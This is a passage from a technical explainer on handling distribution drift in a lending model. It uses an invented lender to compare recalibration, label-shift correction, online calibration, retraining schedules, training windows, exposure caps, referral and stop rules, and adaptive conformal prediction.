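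Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, adjusts only a and leaves b at zero. It suits a model that is generally too confident or too cautious, but it corrects poorly for a change in the overall rate. The table compares the three methods, using a temperature chosen to match the 5.7% average.

| Correction to the invented lender's model | Predictions for A and B | ECE if both groups changed | ECE if only B changed |
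|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% and 8% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Odds × 1.53 | 3.0% and 11.7% | 0.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Temperature scaling, a = 0.857 | 3.4% and 11.0% | 0.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Platt scaling | The true rates in either case | 0 | 0 |

Platt scaling scores perfectly here because the table assumes that the lender knows the true rates. In practice, the lender often can't tell from one month of outcomes which case applies, because group A's expected defaults are 14 in one case and 21 in the other, and chance moves the count by about four.

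Isotonic regression is more flexible still, because it assumes only that a higher prediction should never receive a lower corrected probability. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction and, wherever the observed rate falls as the prediction rises, merges the neighbouring cases and gives them their joint rate, until no falls remain. If three equally large bands of borrowers had observed default rates of 3%, 9% and 7%, the corrected rates would be 3%, 8% and 8%.

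Isotonic regression's flexibility lets it fit noise as well as real errors. Liu cites experiments by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana in which it matched or beat Platt scaling once there were more than about 1,000 cases, although the number varied with the model. A lender would probably need more, because 1,000 of its loans contain only 57 defaults.

None of these methods changes how the model ranks borrowers, as long as a is positive, so if group A became riskier than group B, the lender would have to retrain the model.

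### Correcting before outcomes arrive

If an analyst assumes label shift, new inputs alone can reveal the new overall rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use a model's past record to do this. For the invented lender, 63.2% of past defaulters and 28.7% of past repayers were in group B. Under label shift these shares stay the same, so the new default rate q must satisfy

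share of borrowers in group B = q × 63.2% + (1 − q) × 28.7%

A share of 30% gives the old rate of 3.8%, and a share of 30.7% gives roughly 5.7%.

The other main method, an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm from Saerens and colleagues, works with the probabilities:

1. Start with the old overall rate.
2. Correct every new applicant's probability with the odds formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new overall rate.
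4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always correcting the original probabilities, until the rate stops changing.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) says that EM performed best in earlier comparisons but relies on calibrated probabilities. Lipton and colleagues' method works even with an uncalibrated model, if the model's predictions differ enough between outcomes. EM also needs the right starting rate. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains that this is the rate implied by the model's probabilities, and that it may differ from the rate in any training set when the model is used without task-specific training.

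Both methods would work badly for this lender. Group B's monthly share typically varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance, which moves the estimated default rate by about 4.2 points, more than the old rate itself. A model that separated defaulters from repayers more sharply would give a steadier estimate, but more data would not help if the label-shift assumption were wrong. Under the real drift, the mix stays the same, so both methods would estimate 3.8% and make no correction. Under the harmless covariate shift to an even split, both would estimate a default rate of about 62%, when the true rate is 5.0%.

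### Economic factors and expert overlays

A lender that lacks recent loan outcomes can instead take the new default rate from an economic forecast. An economist estimates how defaults have moved with interest rates and unemployment, and the lender turns the forecast into a multiplier for each borrower's odds of default. Upstart's index is similar, but is expressed as a multiple of normal defaults. The forecast relies on past relationships that a change of policy may alter, and a single multiplier adjusts every borrower's odds equally even when only some borrowers become riskier.

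Tasche stresses that a target rate alone doesn't determine the individual probabilities. In an artificial example with 17 credit grades, Tasche raised the target rate from 1% to 5% and compared eight methods. The label-shift formula overshot, with an average of 6.0%, because the new mix of grades didn't fit its assumption. The other methods came close to 5% but gave individual borrowers different probabilities. Simple multiplication, capped at 100%, raised the implied AUC from 0.80 to 0.95, without any evidence that the model had become better at ranking borrowers.

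Bank capital requirements rise steeply at low default probabilities and then level off, so a method that exaggerates the differences between borrowers can make a portfolio look safer than it is. Tasche prefers to set the two parameters of a Platt-style formula so that the average default probability reaches the target and the implied AUC stays at its old value. This is a cautious choice, but it can be wrong. If only the lender's group B changed, the AUC would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, and the lender would need outcomes by group to detect it.

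An expert overlay is a manual adjustment for information the model lacks. In the earlier example of a town whose main employer closes, a credit officer who reads the news could raise the predicted risk of borrowers there months before the first default. But the adjustment may be wrong, or stay in place after the reason for it has gone. An overlay should therefore have a written reason, an expiry date and its own check against outcomes.

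Lenders also need to avoid counting the same change twice. Suppose the invented lender adds an overlay that multiplies the odds by 1.53 when interest rates rise. Four months later, it compares outcomes with the model's original predictions, finds that they need a multiplier of 1.53, and applies this on top of the overlay. Its average prediction is now 8.3%, when the true rate is 5.7%. It should have compared outcomes with the adjusted predictions, or removed the overlay before applying the new multiplier.

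Some adjusted probabilities are deliberately too high. Tasche notes that regulators may require conservative estimates and that banks use them in stress tests. Such an estimate is not a calibrated probability, so the lender should store it separately from its best estimate. Otherwise, an agent that uses it to set prices will turn away good customers, and the safety margin will show up as an error in the next calibration check.

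### Updating after every outcome

Online calibration updates the correction as each outcome arrives. The theory starts from a game in which a forecaster states a probability each round, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses whether the event happens. If the method involves no randomness, the opponent can always keep the forecaster miscalibrated by making the event happen only when the forecast is 50% or less. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses partly at random between forecasts can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

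Their guarantee limits the total calibration error, which is the gap between the number of events predicted and the number that occurred, summed over every forecast value. Over T rounds, this total grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average error per forecast shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3). Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered the exponent to about 0.663, the first explicit figure below two thirds. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee an exponent below 0.543. The improvement to 0.663 is progress in theory but hardly affects a lender. For the 12,000 loans that the invented lender makes in a year, T^(−1/3) is about 4.4 percentage points, before any constant factor.

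A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. In *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, Gupta and Ramdas (2023) ran an algorithm of this type on historical rainfall, and it learned only to predict the long-run average. They therefore start with a trained model and add two layers.

The first is online Platt scaling, which adjusts a and b after each outcome. Its total log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened, provably stays close to that of the best fixed a and b chosen in hindsight. The gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. Even the best fixed a and b may perform poorly if conditions change back and forth, so this guarantee does not ensure a low loss.

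The second layer is calibeating, a method from Foster and Sergiu Hart. In its simpler form, it sorts forecasts into bins and replaces each new forecast with the average of past outcomes in its bin. If events happened 85% of the time when the forecast was between 70% and 80%, a new forecast in that range becomes 85%. The bins have to suit the task. Gupta and Ramdas mostly used bins 10 points wide, which would put the lender's 2% and 8% in the same bin and give every borrower the same probability.

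Gupta and Ramdas tested these methods on four public datasets after adding drift, for example by sorting a bank's customers roughly by age. Online Platt scaling was better calibrated than a fixed correction, and the simple form of calibeating was better still. Refitting Platt scaling periodically did almost as well on these datasets, though much worse on some simulated drifts, so a lender might lose little by refitting once a month.

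The simple form has no calibration guarantee. A second form, which chooses at random between neighbouring forecasts within each bin, has one that holds for any sequence of outcomes:

expected calibration error ≤ ε ÷ 2 + 2 ÷ (ε × √T)

ε is the width of the bins. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, the lender would need bins one point wide and 1.6 billion outcomes, or more than 130,000 years of lending. Actual errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee itself is of no practical use to a small lender.

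The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole record, not separate groups of borrowers, so predictions that are too high in calm months can offset ones that are too low in strained months. It assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but the invented lender makes 4,000 loans before it learns the first result. Because the method uses random choices, two identical applicants could also get different probabilities, which a lender might struggle to justify.

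### Tests on later data

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that credit-risk models tested on later loans had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.1 to 8.1 percentage points, which recalibration cut to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. But the recalibration used outcomes from the test period itself, which a lender wouldn't have had, so the improvement is closer to an upper limit than to what a lender should expect.

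Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, recalibrated a model using only earlier outcomes. They trained it on loans made before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018, using a dataset of 1.35 million loans. Without recalibration, the average ECE was 3.5 points. Fitting isotonic regression each year to the previous year's loans lowered it to 2.6. This test is still easier than real deployment, because it treats the previous year's outcomes as known, although many of those loans would still have had years to run.

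The yearly correction also seemed to make performance less stable. The average year-to-year change in AUC and ECE combined rose from 0.032 to 0.042. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new correction partly fitted short-lived noise. The evidence is weak, since there were only nine years of data and the intervals for the two figures overlap widely. The interval for the uncorrected model doesn't contain the estimate of 0.032, probably because Rahman and Tabassum resampled the years out of order.

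Liu's test on advertisements offers firmer evidence that recalibration can do harm. It covers 40 million displays over ten days in 2014, with three types of model, each trained three times. Liu corrected each day's predictions with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, fitted to the six hours before the test period. The best correction cut the ECE by 61%, from 0.98 to 0.38 percentage points. But about a third of the corrections increased the error, and the worst more than doubled it.

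In that worst case, the model's predictions had been 0.7 points too low on the previous evening, so the correction raised them. The next day they were already 0.3 points too high without it. The evening didn't represent the following day, and chance is an unlikely explanation because each six-hour sample had at least 620,000 displays.

Liu then varied the length of the sample on a fixed set of 36 corrections. With six hours of data, 13 to 17 of the corrections did harm, depending on the training run, compared with 3 to 5 with twelve hours and 9 to 11 with 24 hours. A sample spread over the twelve hours, with only as many displays as a single hour, achieved 88% of the improvement from the full twelve, so covering more of the day mattered more than having more data. Recalibrating only when the recent ECE was high gave no detectable benefit, because recent errors predicted the next day's errors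 poorly.

The ten days overlap heavily between tests, so twelve hours is not a general rule. For a lender, a single month is probably the equivalent of the evening sample. A correction fitted to the defaults that follow Christmas could be wrong by spring, even if the lender has many loans.

### Damping a correction

An operator can limit these swings by moving only part of the way towards each new estimate:

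new correction = old correction + w × (latest estimate − old correction)

All three quantities are in log-odds, and w lies between 0 and 1. Lowering w from 1 to 0.25 cuts the typical effect of chance on the invented lender's multiplier from about 17% to about 6%, but it also slows the response, as averaging several months of data does. After the real drift, the multiplier should be 1.53, but it would be only about 1.11 after the first month of outcomes and 1.34 after the fourth.

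The best w depends on how much of the gap is likely to be real:

w = V ÷ (V + S)

V is the variance of the true gap between the right correction and the current one, and S is the variance that chance adds to the latest estimate. If the true gap is typically about 0.1 in log-odds, V is 0.01. For the lender's 1,000 monthly loans, S is about 0.027, so w is about 0.27. With 100 times as many loans, w would be 0.97, and damping would hardly be necessary.

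The same formula works for groups. The lender can start from its overall correction and move each group only part of the way towards that group's own estimate. Group A has so few defaults that, with the same V, its own data would get a weight of only about 0.12. A few unlucky defaults are then less likely to change the price for a whole group, but a real change confined to group B would also take longer to show up in that group's probabilities.

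Damping reduces the effect of chance variation, but it doesn't correct for a sample that represents the wrong season, and it responds too slowly to a sudden break. A lender could use a small w in ordinary months and set it to 1 when a drift detector raises an alarm. The first full correction will tend to be slightly too large, because alarms are more likely in months when chance has added to the defaults. If the lender then returns to the small w, later outcomes can bring the correction down without repeating Upstart's overreaction.

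## When to retrain and on which data

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks borrowers, so it can't repair a model that no longer separates risky borrowers from safe ones. Retraining can repair it, because the model relearns from newer cases how inputs relate to outcomes. But retraining takes staff time, computing and testing, and a model trained on too few new cases can be worse than the one it replaces.

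### Four responses to drift

An operator who suspects drift can leave the model alone, recalibrate it, retrain it or redesign it.

| Response | Signs that point to it | Example from the invented lender |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Predicted and actual rates still agree, apart from chance | Loans are now split evenly between the groups, but each group defaults at its old rate |
| Recalibrate | Predictions are too low or too high, but the ranking holds | Default rates rise to 3% and 12% |
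| Retrain | The ranking gets worse, and the existing inputs could correct it | Group A becomes riskier than group B |
| Redesign | Retraining on recent cases doesn't help, or an input has changed its meaning | Defaults jump in one town, and the model doesn't receive borrowers' towns |

In the earlier example of the town whose main employer closes, the 50 group A borrowers who live in the town default at 20% and the other 650 at 2%, so the group as a whole defaults at 3.3%. Either recalibrating or retraining would give everyone in the group a risk of about 3.3%, which is too high for the 650 and far too low for the 50. The lender has to add an input that distinguishes the town's borrowers from the rest.

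The amount of new data also limits the choice. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) points out that drift detectors raise an alarm without showing how much data from after the change is needed to retrain reliably. One month of outcomes is enough for the lender to see that its average prediction is too low, but it includes only 36 defaults in group B, too few to relearn how dozens of inputs affect risk. A lender can therefore recalibrate soon after an alarm and retrain some months later.

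### Schedules, alarms and costs

Many firms retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter. A schedule is easy to plan for, but it wastes effort when the data are stable, and after a sudden change it leaves the old model in use until the next retraining date.

Frequent retraining can also achieve little. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) tested ten models on daily sales of Walmart products and weekly sales of online retailers, with schedules ranging from continuous retraining to none. Less frequent retraining kept the forecasts about as accurate and cut computing costs. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports savings of up to 75%. However, sales models like these normally receive recent sales as an input, so they can adjust without retraining, unlike a loan-default model that receives only facts about the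 borrower.

Other firms retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with retraining on a fixed schedule, using three systems that predict failures of hard drives and computing jobs. Retraining only after an alarm used up to 40% less energy, provided the detector was reliable. Their detectors monitored only inputs, because engineers need a lot of time to establish why a job failed. A lender that relied on such detectors would not retrain after a real drift that left its mix of borrowers unchanged.

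Continuous updating adjusts the model after every outcome or small batch of outcomes. It suits tasks where outcomes arrive within minutes, but a lender that waits four months for labels would always be updating its model on four-month-old loans. Continuous updating also leaves little time to test each version before it makes decisions.

None of these rules considers what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, propose to minimise

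total cost = c × number of retrainings + e × N × sum over periods of the current model's error rate

The ratio α = c ÷ (e × N) compares the cost of one retraining, c, with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, where e is the cost of one mistake and N is the number of predictions per period. The cheapest schedule over T periods provably contains at most T − √(α ÷ L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate between models trained one period apart and tested on the same data. With 12 periods, an α of 0.15 and an L of 0.1 percentage points, this limit is below zero, so the cheapest schedule has no retrainings.

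Under the payoffs given earlier for the invented lender, using the old model after the real drift loses the lender 96 units a month on group B. With an updated model, the lender would stop lending to that group and avoid the loss. If retraining costs 500 units, it pays for itself after just over five months, provided the strained conditions last that long. But multiplying the old probabilities by 1.5 would stop the same loans at almost no cost, so the lender should count only the gains beyond recalibration when deciding whether to retrain.

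How much harm a stale model does also depends on the requests it receives. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), which introduced a cost-based method called CARA, gives the example of a house-price model. If prices have changed for studio apartments but most requests are about mansions, retraining helps little.

Future error rates are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them:

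1. Take several past models and record each one's error rate on every later period.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted.
3. Use it to estimate the range of total costs if the operator retrains now, and the range if the operator keeps the current model.
4. Compare the two at a cautious point, the cost that each option has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and retrain if that cost is lower.

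Their method, UPF, had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets. CARA did slightly better on the seventh, a flight-delay dataset. The table gives results, averaged over repeated trials, for predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall.

| Rule | Retrainings and total cost if α = 0.9 | Retrainings and total cost if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarms (5% level) | 1.0 and 3.27 | 1.0 and 2.47 |
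| UPF | 0.1 and 2.69 | 2.5 and 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 and 2.68 | 5.6 and 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often whether retraining was expensive or cheap, which was too often in the first case and too seldom in the second. UPF retrained at close to the ideal rate when retraining was expensive, but less than half as often as it should have when it was cheap. UPF also needs a record of past models, and Regol and colleagues mostly used seven earlier periods. If those periods were all calm, the regression has no data on how quickly a model fails in a crisis.

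### How much history to use

When a lender retrains a model, it has to decide how far back its data should go. Including older loans reduces the effect of chance on its estimates, but those loans may reflect conditions that no longer hold. The simplest case is a single default rate, estimated as the average over the last w months.

Suppose the invented lender makes n loans a month, its default rate is close to p, and the rate rises by d each month. Its estimate of next month's rate has two sources of error:

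- Chance. The average covers n × w loans, so its variance is p(1 − p) ÷ (nw).
- Age. The newest month in the window is one month older than the month the lender wants to predict, and the oldest is w months older. The average age is (w + 1) ÷ 2 months, so the estimate is too low by d(w + 1) ÷ 2. Statisticians call this systematic error bias.

The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

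expected squared error = p(1 − p) ÷ (nw) + (d(w + 1) ÷ 2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero shows that the best window satisfies

w²(w + 1) = 2p(1 − p) ÷ (nd²)

With p at 5%, n at 1,000 and d at 0.1 percentage points, the right side is 95 and the best window, in whole months, is four. With 100 loans a month, it would be about ten. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points. A label delay makes every loan in the window older by the length of the delay.

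| Window | No drift | Drift, no delay | Drift, four-month delay | Drift, twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| 4 months | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 1.49 |
| 12 months | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.86 |
| 24 months | 0.14 | 1.26 | 1.66 | 2.45 |

The delay affects the error more than the length of the window does. With a twelve-month delay, the best window is two months, and its error is still about 1.4 points. A lender with no delay would have a smaller error even with a 24-month window. A lender that gets reliable early signs of default may therefore gain more than one that fine-tunes its window.

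The best training window varies greatly between tasks. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 120 to 240 months worked well in tests on monthly inflation. A four-month window would contain only four observations, so its estimates would be far too noisy.

An operator can reduce the weight of old data gradually instead of dropping it at a fixed age. If each month counts 60% as much as the next, the invented lender's typical error under steady drift with no delay is again 0.43 points. Gradual weighting doesn't improve accuracy here, but it avoids the jump in the estimate that occurs when an unusual month drops out of a fixed window.

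### Data from before a break

Discarding all data from before a sudden break can make forecasts worse, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. Including older data adds bias but reduces variance, and the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias. They proved for linear regression, under simplifying assumptions, that the best window includes more old data when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the data are noisier after it than before.

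Suppose the invented lender's default rate jumps from 3.8% to 4.3%, and it has one month of outcomes from after the jump. If it estimates the new rate from that month alone, its typical error is 0.64 percentage points. Adding the three months before the jump lowers the error to 0.48 points. Once the lender has six months of new outcomes, old data barely help. If the rate had instead jumped to 5.7%, adding one old month to the one new month would have raised the error from 0.73 to 1.06 points.

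In practice, the lender knows neither the size of the break nor its exact date. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) explains that the size is hardest to estimate just after a break, when it matters most. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest holding back the latest data and choosing the window that would have predicted them best, which may work well for a large, clear break. They also suggest averaging the forecasts from several windows, which is likely to be better for smaller breaks.

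Averaging estimates from several training windows reduces the damage from choosing a bad one. For the invented lender, the average of the estimates from 4, 12 and 24 months has a typical error of 0.74 points under the steady drift and 0.19 points with no drift. The average is never the best result in the table, but it avoids the 24-month window's error of 1.26 points.

Another approach adjusts the window as data arrive. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, look for the longest window whose estimate is consistent with more recent data. They reject a candidate window if its estimate fits any shorter, more recent window much worse than that window's own estimate does. To decide what counts as "much worse", they resample the data in the shorter window many times and measure how much the fit varies by chance.

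On historical financial data, the new method and an earlier one of the same kind responded to the 2008 crisis and the pandemic sooner than fixed windows did. The new method did not perform best in every simulation. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) reports that, in simulated economic forecasts, choosing windows from data lost almost no accuracy when relationships were stable. Under breaks or smooth change, it reduced the relative error by at least 0.28, on a scale where using all the data scores 1.

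### Reusing old models and similar periods

Some regimes come back, so if the invented lender keeps both its calm model (2% and 8%) and its strained one (3% and 12%), it doesn't have to relearn either. Choosing between stored models also takes less data than training a new one. Suppose the lender uses the strained model whenever a month's 1,000 loans produce 48 or more defaults. It would choose the wrong model in about 6% of calm months and 10% of strained ones. If it instead relearned group B's default rate from the same month, its estimate would typically be off by 1.9 percentage points.

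An ensemble combines several models, often giving more weight to those with lower recent errors. This avoids having to choose a single model, but a poor model can make the combined prediction worse. Baier, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems*, compared an ensemble with switching between models on hourly demand for New York taxis from 2012 to mid-2018. The two models were a neural network retrained once a year and a simple rule that predicted the previous hour's demand. The ensemble's error was 58.4 trips an hour, compared with 50.5 for the network, because the simple rule nearly always kept some weight.

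The switching method used whichever model had the lower average error over the last six hours. During a blizzard in January 2015, it changed to the simple rule, which followed the collapse in demand while the network kept predicting a normal day. The method used the rule in only 706 of 56,951 hours. Its error was 8.4% lower than the network's in those hours and 0.2% lower over the whole period.

Switching models in response to ADWIN's alarms instead raised the error to 97.7 trips. An alarm shows that a model's errors have changed, but not which model is now better. Baier and colleagues' approach avoids this problem but requires the true demand within the hour. A lender could use each group's latest default rate as its simple model, but that rate would be four months out of date.

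Retrieval looks for similar periods in the past and uses them to inform a prediction, without retraining the model. A lender expecting higher interest rates could give extra weight to loans from earlier years with high rates. Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *History Rhymes*, tested a version of this for share prices:

1. Describe each day by its news headlines and by inflation, unemployment, economic growth and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.
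2. Find the five most similar earlier days between 2007 and 2023.
3. Average the numerical summaries of those days' news, and combine the result with current price data.
4. Predict whether the share price will be higher at the next opening.

The model was trained on the S&P 500 index and tested unchanged on Apple and Exxon Mobil shares in 2024. On Apple, retrieval with economic data achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, while the alternatives lost money. On Exxon, a model with only numerical market data also made a profit, and its Sharpe ratio was higher, at 1.39 compared with 0.61. The Exxon result contradicts the paper's claim that only retrieval with economic data produced positive trading results.

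The retrieval model's AUC was 0.50 on Apple and 0.54 on Exxon, hardly better than chance. The test covered only two shares over one year and left out trading costs, so the profits could easily be luck. Even a close match may also be a poor guide to what happens next. Khanna and colleagues list the closest past days for three dates in January, February and September 2024, and all three lists include 31 January 2020, shortly before the pandemic crash.

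### Forgetting rare crises

A short training window that suits current conditions soon contains no data from the last crisis. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* reports that the short windows forecasters used during the financial crisis did not reflect past turbulence. A model that updates continuously can lose the same information, because thousands of cases from calm periods gradually override what it learned from a few months of crisis.

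If the lender keeps crisis data in the main training set, the model also needs an input that distinguishes crisis from calm, such as the interest rate, as with the earlier pool of calm and strained loans. The lender can instead store the crisis data separately. Bank regulators make a similar separation. Li, Lyu and Wang note that the Basel rules on banks' market risk require at least 250 observations, and an additional 12-month period of stress for estimates of average losses in the worst cases.

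The hypothetical lender could estimate today's default rate from the last few months of data and use its worst year on record to set limits. It should also store the inputs, outcomes and model version from that year. Without the inputs, it could not test a future model under the same conditions.

### Whether regular retraining prevents degradation

Retraining gives a model newer data, but the model starts to age again immediately. For a master's thesis at the University of Padua, *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (2023), Víquez Segura built on Vela and colleagues' ageing test to find out how much retraining helps. The data were weekly US avocado sales and demand for New York taxis. The models were gradient-boosted trees, a random forest, a penalised linear regression and a neural network.

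In the avocado test, Víquez Segura trained each model on a random 52-week period, tested it on the next 12 weeks and then measured its errors over another 12 weeks of simulated use. Víquez Segura then retrained the model twice, each time with 12 more weeks of data, and used each version for the following 12 weeks. The test ran 3,000 times for each type of model. The taxi test used one year of training data and 90-day periods, with 1,500 runs. The neural network never predicted taxi demand well enough to be included, which left seven combinations of model and data.

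The thesis concludes that retraining tends to help but does not solve the problem, because most of the error curves still rose during use. The individual results are weaker than "tends to help" suggests:

| Model | Avocado sales | Taxi demand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Improved with retraining | Worst after the second retraining |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Worst after the first retraining, then about the same as without any | Little change |
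| Random forest | Worst after the second retraining | No clear difference |
| Neural network | Large differences between versions, but errors stayed fairly level during use | Not included |

These results don't show that retraining is useless, because the thesis never compared an old and a retrained model on the same weeks. Each retrained model faced a later period, which may have been harder to predict. Every model was also 12 weeks or 90 days out of date when its simulated use began, because the test period came between training and use. And the training set only grew, so retraining never removed old data that no longer applied.

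Other evidence suggests that fresh data can help. In the experiments by Cai and Ye described earlier, training up to the test period improved results, and Cabrera Martin and colleagues often got the highest accuracy from constant retraining on recent data. Zanotti's results show that the benefit can be negligible. A lender's gain from retraining probably depends on whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and on whether its newest outcomes already reflect the change.

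A lender can measure this by comparing candidates on the same recent loans. Suppose it has outcomes for loans made up to June. It can train a new model on loans up to March, using only outcomes known by the end of March, and recalibrate the old model on the same data. It then tests both, along with the unchanged old model, on loans from April to June. If the retrained model does no better than the recalibrated one, the lender can keep the recalibrated one. If it does clearly better, the lender can retrain on all the data up to June and release the new version in stages. This comparison covers only applicants the old agent approved, so it can't show how the new model would do on applicants the old agent rejected.

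## Setting safety bounds and updating them

Recalibrating or retraining a model changes its predictions but not the agent's limits. The operator has to recalculate those limits from the new risk estimate and decide in advance who may raise or lower them.

### From a default rate to a loan cap

An exposure cap limits how much an agent can put at risk. Suppose the invented lender will accept a loss of at most $3 million on each month's loans, and loses 60% of a loan's value when the borrower defaults. If it knew the default rate, its cap on monthly lending would be

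cap = loss budget ÷ (share lost on default × default rate)

The lender has only an estimate of the rate, so it uses a 95% upper limit, a figure that lies above the true rate in about 95% of samples. For a rate p measured on n loans, a common approximation is

upper limit = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 38 defaults in 1,000 loans, the upper limit is about 4.8% and the cap about $104 million. With 57 defaults, the upper limit is about 6.9% and the cap about $72 million. If each loan is for $100,000, the lender can make its usual 1,000 loans under the first cap but only about 720 under the second. It learns of the 57 defaults four months late, and until then each month's loans lose about $3.4 million.

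The 95% also protects less than it seems to, because it allows for error in the estimated default rate but not for chance variation in next month's defaults. If the lender lends the full $104 million after a month with 38 defaults, it will exceed its budget of 50 defaults about one time in nine. A cap of about $96 million would reduce that to one time in twenty. These estimates assume that borrowers default independently, but a recession makes many of them default together.

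The covariate shift left the lender's model correct, but it makes this cap too loose. With loans split evenly between the groups, 1,000 loans produce 50 defaults and use up the whole budget, yet a cap calculated from the old mix still allows slightly more lending. The lender could instead cap the total predicted loss, adding up each loan's amount × 60% × predicted default risk. That total rises with group B's share of loans. Under the real drift, though, the predictions are wrong, so the total stays at $2.3 million while the actual loss is $3.4 million.

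The lender therefore needs both caps, one based on predictions and one on outcomes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a safeguard can fail along with the system it protects if both rely on the same corrupted data. The survey is mostly about robots and self-driving cars, but the same reasoning applies to lending.

A limit on average loss can miss rare, severe losses. Suppose a lender loses $2 million in 95% of months and $20 million in the other 5%. Its average monthly loss is $2.9 million, so it meets a $3 million limit on the average. It also meets a rule that losses must stay below $3 million in 95% of months. But it would fail a $3 million limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of months, which risk managers call conditional value at risk, because that average is $20 million.

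### Referring cases and stopping

A confidence threshold determines which cases the agent may decide alone. With the payoffs used earlier, lending is profitable when the default risk is below 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The lender could let the agent approve a group if the upper limit on its default rate is below 9.1%, decline it if the lower limit is above 9.1%, and refer everyone else to a person.

With one calm month of outcomes, group A's upper limit is 2.9%, so the agent approves. Group B's range is 5.4% to 10.6%, so the agent refers 300 applications to staff. A full year of calm outcomes narrows that range to 7.3% to 8.7%, and the agent can approve group B as well. After the real drift, one month of new outcomes gives a range of 8.9% to 15.1%, so the agent goes back to referring applications to staff. Two months give 9.8% to 14.2%, so the agent should decline.

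These ranges measure only how much chance affects the estimate. In the first strained month, the agent's year of calm data still gives a narrow range around 8%, so it approves group B without referring anyone, although the true rate is 12%. Such a threshold works only if recent outcomes feed into it or a drift alarm can override it.

Some conditions should stop the agent because they make its risk estimate meaningless or show that the estimate is badly wrong. A lender might stop automatic approvals if its interest-rate feed has not updated for a day, or if applicants' incomes fall outside the range in the training data. It could also stop them when more than 70 of 1,000 borrowers miss their first payment. That threshold is about three standard errors above the normal 50, so chance alone would rarely trigger the stop. After the real drift, the stop would trigger in the first month about 90%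 of the time.

The lender also needs a fallback for when the system stops. If staff can review only 100 applications a day, it has to decide beforehand which ones they take and what happens to the rest. Wang and colleagues want evaluations to report what a system does when no option meets its limits, because a system can appear safe by stopping often.

### Conformal prediction and why drift breaks it

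The upper limit above relies on a formula for how default counts vary by chance. Conformal prediction replaces the formula with the model's own past errors, and works with any model. Suppose the invented lender forecasts 38 defaults a month and has recorded its errors for 19 calm months:

1. Sort the 19 errors by size, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low.
2. Take the 18th smallest. Suppose it is 10 defaults.
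3. Add and subtract it from the next forecast, which gives a range of 28 to 48 defaults.

This range has a 90% chance of containing the next count if the 19 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. The next count falls within the range if its error is among the 18 smallest, which has an 18 in 20 chance of happening.

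Drift breaks the assumption. After the real drift, the lender's expected number of defaults is 57 a month. If the forecast stays at 38, new errors tend to be larger than all the old ones, and the range of 28 to 48 contains the actual count only about 12% of the time.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes two earlier methods that restore the guarantee for particular kinds of change. The first handles covariate shift by reweighting past cases to match the new mix. For the lender's shift to an even split, each old loan in group B would count 1.67 times and each one in group A 0.71 times. This method fails under real drift because it assumes that each group still defaults at its old rate. The second widens the range enough to cover any new distribution within a chosen distance of the old one. It can allow for real drift, but the operator has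 to guess the size of the drift before seeing any data from it.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed to let the misses themselves set the width of the range. They keep a working level, which is the share of past errors that the range leaves out, and update it after every outcome:

new level = old level + step × (target miss rate − miss)

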